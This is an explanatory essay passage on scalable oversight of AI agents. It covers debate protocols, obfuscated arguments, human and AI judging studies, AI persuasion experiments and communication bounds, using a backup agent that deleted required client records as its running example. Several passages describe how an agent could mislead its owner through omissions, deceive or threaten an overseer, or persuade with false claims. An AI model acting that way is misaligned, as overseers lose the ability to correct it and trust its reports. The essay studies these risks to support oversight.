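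Not everything in M − H is worth learning. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined a model that plays normal chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Some of what looks like a deep concept in such a model may be a habit that works only in familiar positions.

### A model that teaches its user

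The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero questions. Schut and colleagues suggest that a student should be able to play a different move and see how AlphaZero responds. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that a language model should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand the model itself over many turns of conversation. It tracks what the person knows and where they are confused, and it offers explanations they didn't ask for.

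The main example is an imaginary chess program that can talk. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, names one of its own concepts "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can already do, a range the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. People read slowly, so a teacher who knows the student can save time by skipping what is familiar.

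Existing tools do only part of this. Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025) built *KnowThyself*, a chat assistant that takes a question about a model, runs a suitable analysis and explains the result. People who can't write the code for such an analysis can use it, but they still have to know what to ask. Kim and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, and nobody appears to have published a trial of the full idea with users.

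The main objection is that a model could use information about the reader to mislead as well as to teach. Suppose the backup agent's owner is an accountant who can't read shell commands. An agent with this information could translate the `find` command into "I deleted every client file more than two years old", which the owner would understand. The same information would help it predict which omissions the owner wouldn't notice. Training on users' approval could teach it to leave such things out, even if it had no intention to deceive.

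Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit a deceptive model, and recommend inspecting the model's internals where the stakes are high. They wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and wanted people to use this period to catch up. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers change its activations, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A lying model would then have to keep its account consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. This might well expose some lies, but it is untested and requires access to the model's internals, which the owner of an accounting firm doesn't have.

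Even an honest model may explain itself badly. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model's fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Each explanation also depends on the questions the user happened to ask, so researchers can't easily repeat a conversation or compare two methods. Kim and colleagues propose ending the conversation with a written summary that other people could check, and using language models in place of some of the human users in tests.

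Models used as stand-ins for people could give misleading results because they may respond to words that a person can't interpret, as "lack" shows. Some tools are already meant for machines to read. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed statistical models whose behaviour a language model can predict from their printed form. A high score on that test is not evidence that a person could make the same predictions.

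A test of teaching therefore needs people and a comparison. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a suitable design: learners practised chess tactics with useful explanations, empty ones or none, and then faced new positions. For the backup agent, three groups of owners could receive the agent's lessons, an equally long text with no useful content, or the usual half-page report. Each owner would then predict which files the agent would delete from a disk they hadn't seen before. If the first group predicted best, the lessons would have taught them something about the agent, even if some of what it told them was false. An agent that behaved differently after the test could still mislead all three groups.

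## How much communication oversight needs

A person who can't predict what an agent will do can still check particular things it has done, and checking often takes much less information than understanding. Suppose an agent reports that a 600-digit number is not prime. The work behind this claim might fill a book, but if the agent also supplies two smaller numbers whose product is the original, anyone can confirm the claim with one multiplication. Such evidence is called a certificate. This one takes about 2,000 bits, and it works even if the agent is dishonest, because false factors give the wrong product.

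Some claims have short proofs although their opposites don't. One file name is enough to prove that the backup agent deleted a record the firm must keep. No single file can prove that it deleted no such record, so the owner would have to check every file. The owner can instead give a second AI system a reason to find a counterexample. The owner then checks any file it names, and if it searches hard and names none, that is some evidence that the backup agent deleted no such record.

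### Debate before a limited judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a general method. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person judges which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins. The method depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, training the systems on wins and losses should push both towards the truth, even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

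One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims 173. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each part. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is false, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
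|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 1,001 alone, after ten halvings | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to claim that 1,001 is prime. Bob replies that 7 × 143 = 1,001, and the judge checks that product. The judge has done ten additions and one multiplication, and Bob's ten choices conveyed 10 bits. A debate about the primes below 2⁶⁴, of which there are about 4 × 10¹⁷, would take 64 halvings.

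In general, let q be the question, x Alice's statement, y Bob's reply and H the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins. A certificate and a two-step debate then establish different things:

Certificate: there is an x for which H(q, x) = 1

Debate: there is an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y Bob chooses

Certificates that a computer can check quickly cover a class of problems called NP. Debate with more turns and perfect play covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

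Interactive proofs, an older idea, cover the same class of problems with only one untrusted prover. The verifier tests the prover with random questions, whereas debate relies on an opponent. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, points out that interactive proofs require mathematically precise problems, and that their main theorem no longer holds if some steps involve asking a person for a judgement.

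Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. That comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge had only two digits to choose between in the debates. When it could pick any of the ten and every mistake counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won 74.4 percent of the time, still a clear gain over random pixels with the same number shown.

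A debate about the backup could be very short. The agent says it made room on the disk and the backup works. A critic replies that the agent deleted the 2021 accounts and there is no other copy. The owner can check this by looking in one folder, and may then remember the seven-year rule, which the critic doesn't need to know.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A debate can come down to one step only if someone can find the faulty step. Suppose Alice and Bob both know from a quick test that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but neither can factor it. Alice argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none between X and the number itself. One of these claims must be false, but to say which, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that for a well-chosen number of this size. He can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater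 could say the same about a sound argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it arose spontaneously in earlier experiments. The problem is worse for long arguments, because checking a few steps at random will rarely find the faulty one.

An earlier reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), gives rules under which the honest side can win with limited computing power. But according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, these rules require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. A programming agent would have to document how and why every part of its code works. Debate then reduces communication much less, although the judge still doesn't have to read the whole argument.

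Their own protocol gives the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that claim, and they repeat the process until the judge can settle the matter directly.

Bob can now give low probabilities to all the claims he can't confirm, without having to find the flaw. Alice wins only if she can point to a probability that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob with roughly as much computing power as a dishonest Alice can win against her on average.

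However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 steps, all of them true. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99 percent and the doubts are independent, the conclusion's probability falls to 37 percent, yet Alice may be unable to show that a 1 percent doubt is unreasonable. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for "stable" arguments, in which small changes to these probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. An argument that code works might be stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, because no single test has to be decisive.

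The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem until three of the authors corrected it. Under the corrected result, the protocol errs towards rejecting arguments. This is safer for an overseer than wrongly accepting them, but some sound plans would never get approval. The theorem also assumes idealised debaters, so it doesn't establish how real judges respond to a debate.

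### What judges do with a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn, so a debate took about two and a half minutes to read. By design, roughly half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

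| What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single AI adviser, assigned the right or wrong answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028), and the adviser produced no gain. But 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the effect was not statistically significant in their own test (p = 1.0).

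When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. These mixed results matter because developers would like AI judges to replace people in most debates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In the experiments, one model answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The table shows how much better the judge scored when it heard from both the critic and the model that gave the answer, rather than from that model alone. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

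| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern makes sense because pointing out a faulty step is useful only if the judge looks at the step.

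One critique gave most of the benefit, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for a person with little time to read, at least where running code can check a claim. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes another way to keep checks short. The AI systems cooperate rather than compete, reducing a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

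### Sharing the work of rating

People can also save time by judging only the cases where they are likely to do better than an AI system. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. For each sentence, an AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed.

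The AI rater was right 87.7 percent of the time, individual people 75.1 percent, and a majority vote among several people 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI was right 89.3 percent of the time overall.

So people had to rate only 15 percent of the sentences. With five or six people rating each sentence, at the study's pace of about 25 ratings an hour, that cuts the human work from about 420 hours to about 60.

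Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised the combined accuracy to 91.3 percent. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall they did no better than without help. Two opposed AI arguments, much like a one-round debate, neither misled nor helped people.

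The benefit faded with practice. In a later round, individuals without assistance rated 82.7 percent of the full set correctly. The quotations no longer improved their ratings of the uncertain sentences, and seeing the complete AI output, with its verdict and confidence, now made those ratings less accurate. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI still helped, and the combination was right 90.3 percent of the time.

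This method depends on the AI being unsure in the cases where it is wrong. The backup agent had no reason to doubt the deletion, so if its confidence had determined what the owner saw, the owner would have seen nothing.

### Influence through the same channel

An AI system that can explain something to a person can use the same words to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion in nearly 19,000 text conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and could win cash prizes.

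| Persuader | Words per message | Time per message | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 s | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 59 | 110 s | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 s | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 s | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without this limit and 12 with it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

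In a separate experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who returned. But an agent seeking approval for a deletion needs its owner to stay persuaded for only a few seconds. This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade, and the participants were not supervising its work.

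Slowing an AI down also has a drawback, because a limit on words restricts informative ones as well as misleading ones. Participants said they learned less from the limited version, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, considered a much tighter limit for a related method called amplification, in which an overseer splits a task among AI assistants. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever the assistants send, and who can judge a whole report, use background knowledge and notice that something is missing. But some possible message might deceive or threaten the overseer into helping a harmful plan.

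A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only messages from a small fixed set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ would probably not. A message from these sets carries at most about 27 or 100 bits, respectively, which is roughly 10 or 38 words of typical English at a low estimate of 2.6 bits a word. Developers could in principle test the overseer's response to every message in the smaller set beforehand, but not in the larger one.

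Such an overseer could answer "Are the 2021 accounts under seven years old?" but could not read the half-page report on the backup. Someone would first have to break the job into questions that short. Breaking it up loses the knowledge people use only when they see the whole, such as the meaning of a paragraph they are translating. The seven-year rule came from the owner's general knowledge of the firm, so a low-bandwidth overseer would apply it only if someone had already included a question about the accounts' age.

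### How many bits agreement takes

Theorems about agreement give another way to estimate how much a person and an AI system must tell each other. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same beliefs can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's estimate, and both know that they do, the estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence.

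Suppose deleting an archive is safe if and only if a copy exists and no client has a dispute under way. The agent knows whether there is a copy, the owner knows whether there is a dispute, and each thinks the other condition has a 50 percent chance of being met. The agent has found a copy, so it tells the owner that deletion has a 50 percent chance of being safe. It would have said zero without a copy, so the owner learns that one exists. The owner knows there is no dispute and replies "100 percent", and the agent agrees.

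Scott Aaronson later showed that such exchanges can be short. To agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, two parties need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many possible situations there are. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, ignoring constants.

Both results assume that the parties start with the same beliefs, which Nayebi considers unrealistic for a person and an AI system. He drops the assumption and considers N parties who have to agree on M tasks. For each task, two parties agree if their expected values for some quantity f, such as how good an outcome is, satisfy:

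|E₁(f) − E₂(f)| ≤ ε, with a probability of more than 1 − δ

With one task and two parties, his method needs at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible situations. D can be very large. If the owner and the agent must decide whether to keep or delete each of 40 archives, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion.

Nayebi also gives a lower bound. For some tasks and starting beliefs, any method of communicating needs at least on the order of:

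M N² log(1/ε) bits

The logarithm is the cost of stating one number to the required precision. If ε is 0.01, it is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. For one person and one AI system, N² is a constant, so a rough estimate can leave it out. At the human rate of 10 bits per second, agreement then takes:

| Tasks | Bits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,640 | about 11 minutes |
| 1 billion | 6.64 billion | about 21 years without a break |

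Keeping the factor of N² = 4 would make these times four times as long. Either way, the time grows in proportion to the number of tasks, even with a faster interface.

But this is a worst-case bound, so it shows that some sets of tasks need this much communication, not that ordinary ones do. The hard cases are tasks where agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. In a firm, by contrast, a ten-word rule about keeping seven years of records can settle what to do with a billion files. An overseer also doesn't have to agree with an agent on everything, since many choices make no difference to the person. However, real people and AI systems could do much worse than the bound. Nayebi finds that limited computing power and noisy messages can make agreement exponentially slower.

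Agreement also doesn't guarantee that anyone is right. Suppose the only backup of an archive is on one of two disks, and the owner has thrown one disk away. The agent knows which disk has the backup, and the owner knows which disk is gone. Both put the chance that deleting the archive is safe at 50 percent. They agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's number, although if either had named the disk they knew about, which takes one bit, the other would have known whether deletion was safe.

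These theorems assume that each party understands the other's messages. In 2008 the computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan studied what happens when the parties share no language. In their model, a user with limited computing power wants a powerful helper to solve a problem. The user tries one interpretation of the helper's messages after another until a solution passes a check. This works for problems in PSPACE and fails for problems outside it, so the user can get help only with problems whose solutions he or she can check.

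The search can be very slow. If a suitable interpretation takes k bits to specify, the user may have to try about 2ᵏ interpretations, which is about a million for 20 bits and 10³⁰ for 100 bits. People and language models avoid most of this search because they already share English, but the check matters just as much for them. An owner who checked only whether the backup ran would have accepted the agent's misreading of "fix it" as a success.

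### Explanations too long to read

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, has argued that some of its explanations would be too long for anyone to survey. He is right if surveying means reading every word. A person can read about 1.1 billion words in 40 years, at 238 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. A thousand agents, each producing two traces a day as long as the backup agent's, would write more than that in 19 days.

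Better writing can't always solve this. There are far fewer short messages than long ones, so fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. If an agent's choices about a billion files followed no pattern, an exact account of them would need about a billion separate entries.

People may be able to check a conclusion even when the full explanation is too long for anyone to read. Listing all the primes below 2⁶⁴ at one per second would take more than 13 billion years, but a debate about how many there are can reach a single number by halving the range 64 times. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the two sides argue until they have narrowed the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to check that inference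 without knowing what its terms mean.

Yampolskiy's point therefore applies most strongly where such checks fail, either because an argument depends on a great many steps and neither debater can find the weak one, or because the conclusion rests on experience that nobody can break into steps. An overseer can then refuse to act on the argument, but if the argument was correct, its benefits are lost.

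A judge learns less from a check, even a successful one, than from an explanation. The judge of the prime count learns that 173 is wrong, but not why there are 172 primes below 1,024. Similarly, an owner could confirm that no protected record is missing without knowing why the agent chose the archives it did, or what it would choose next time.
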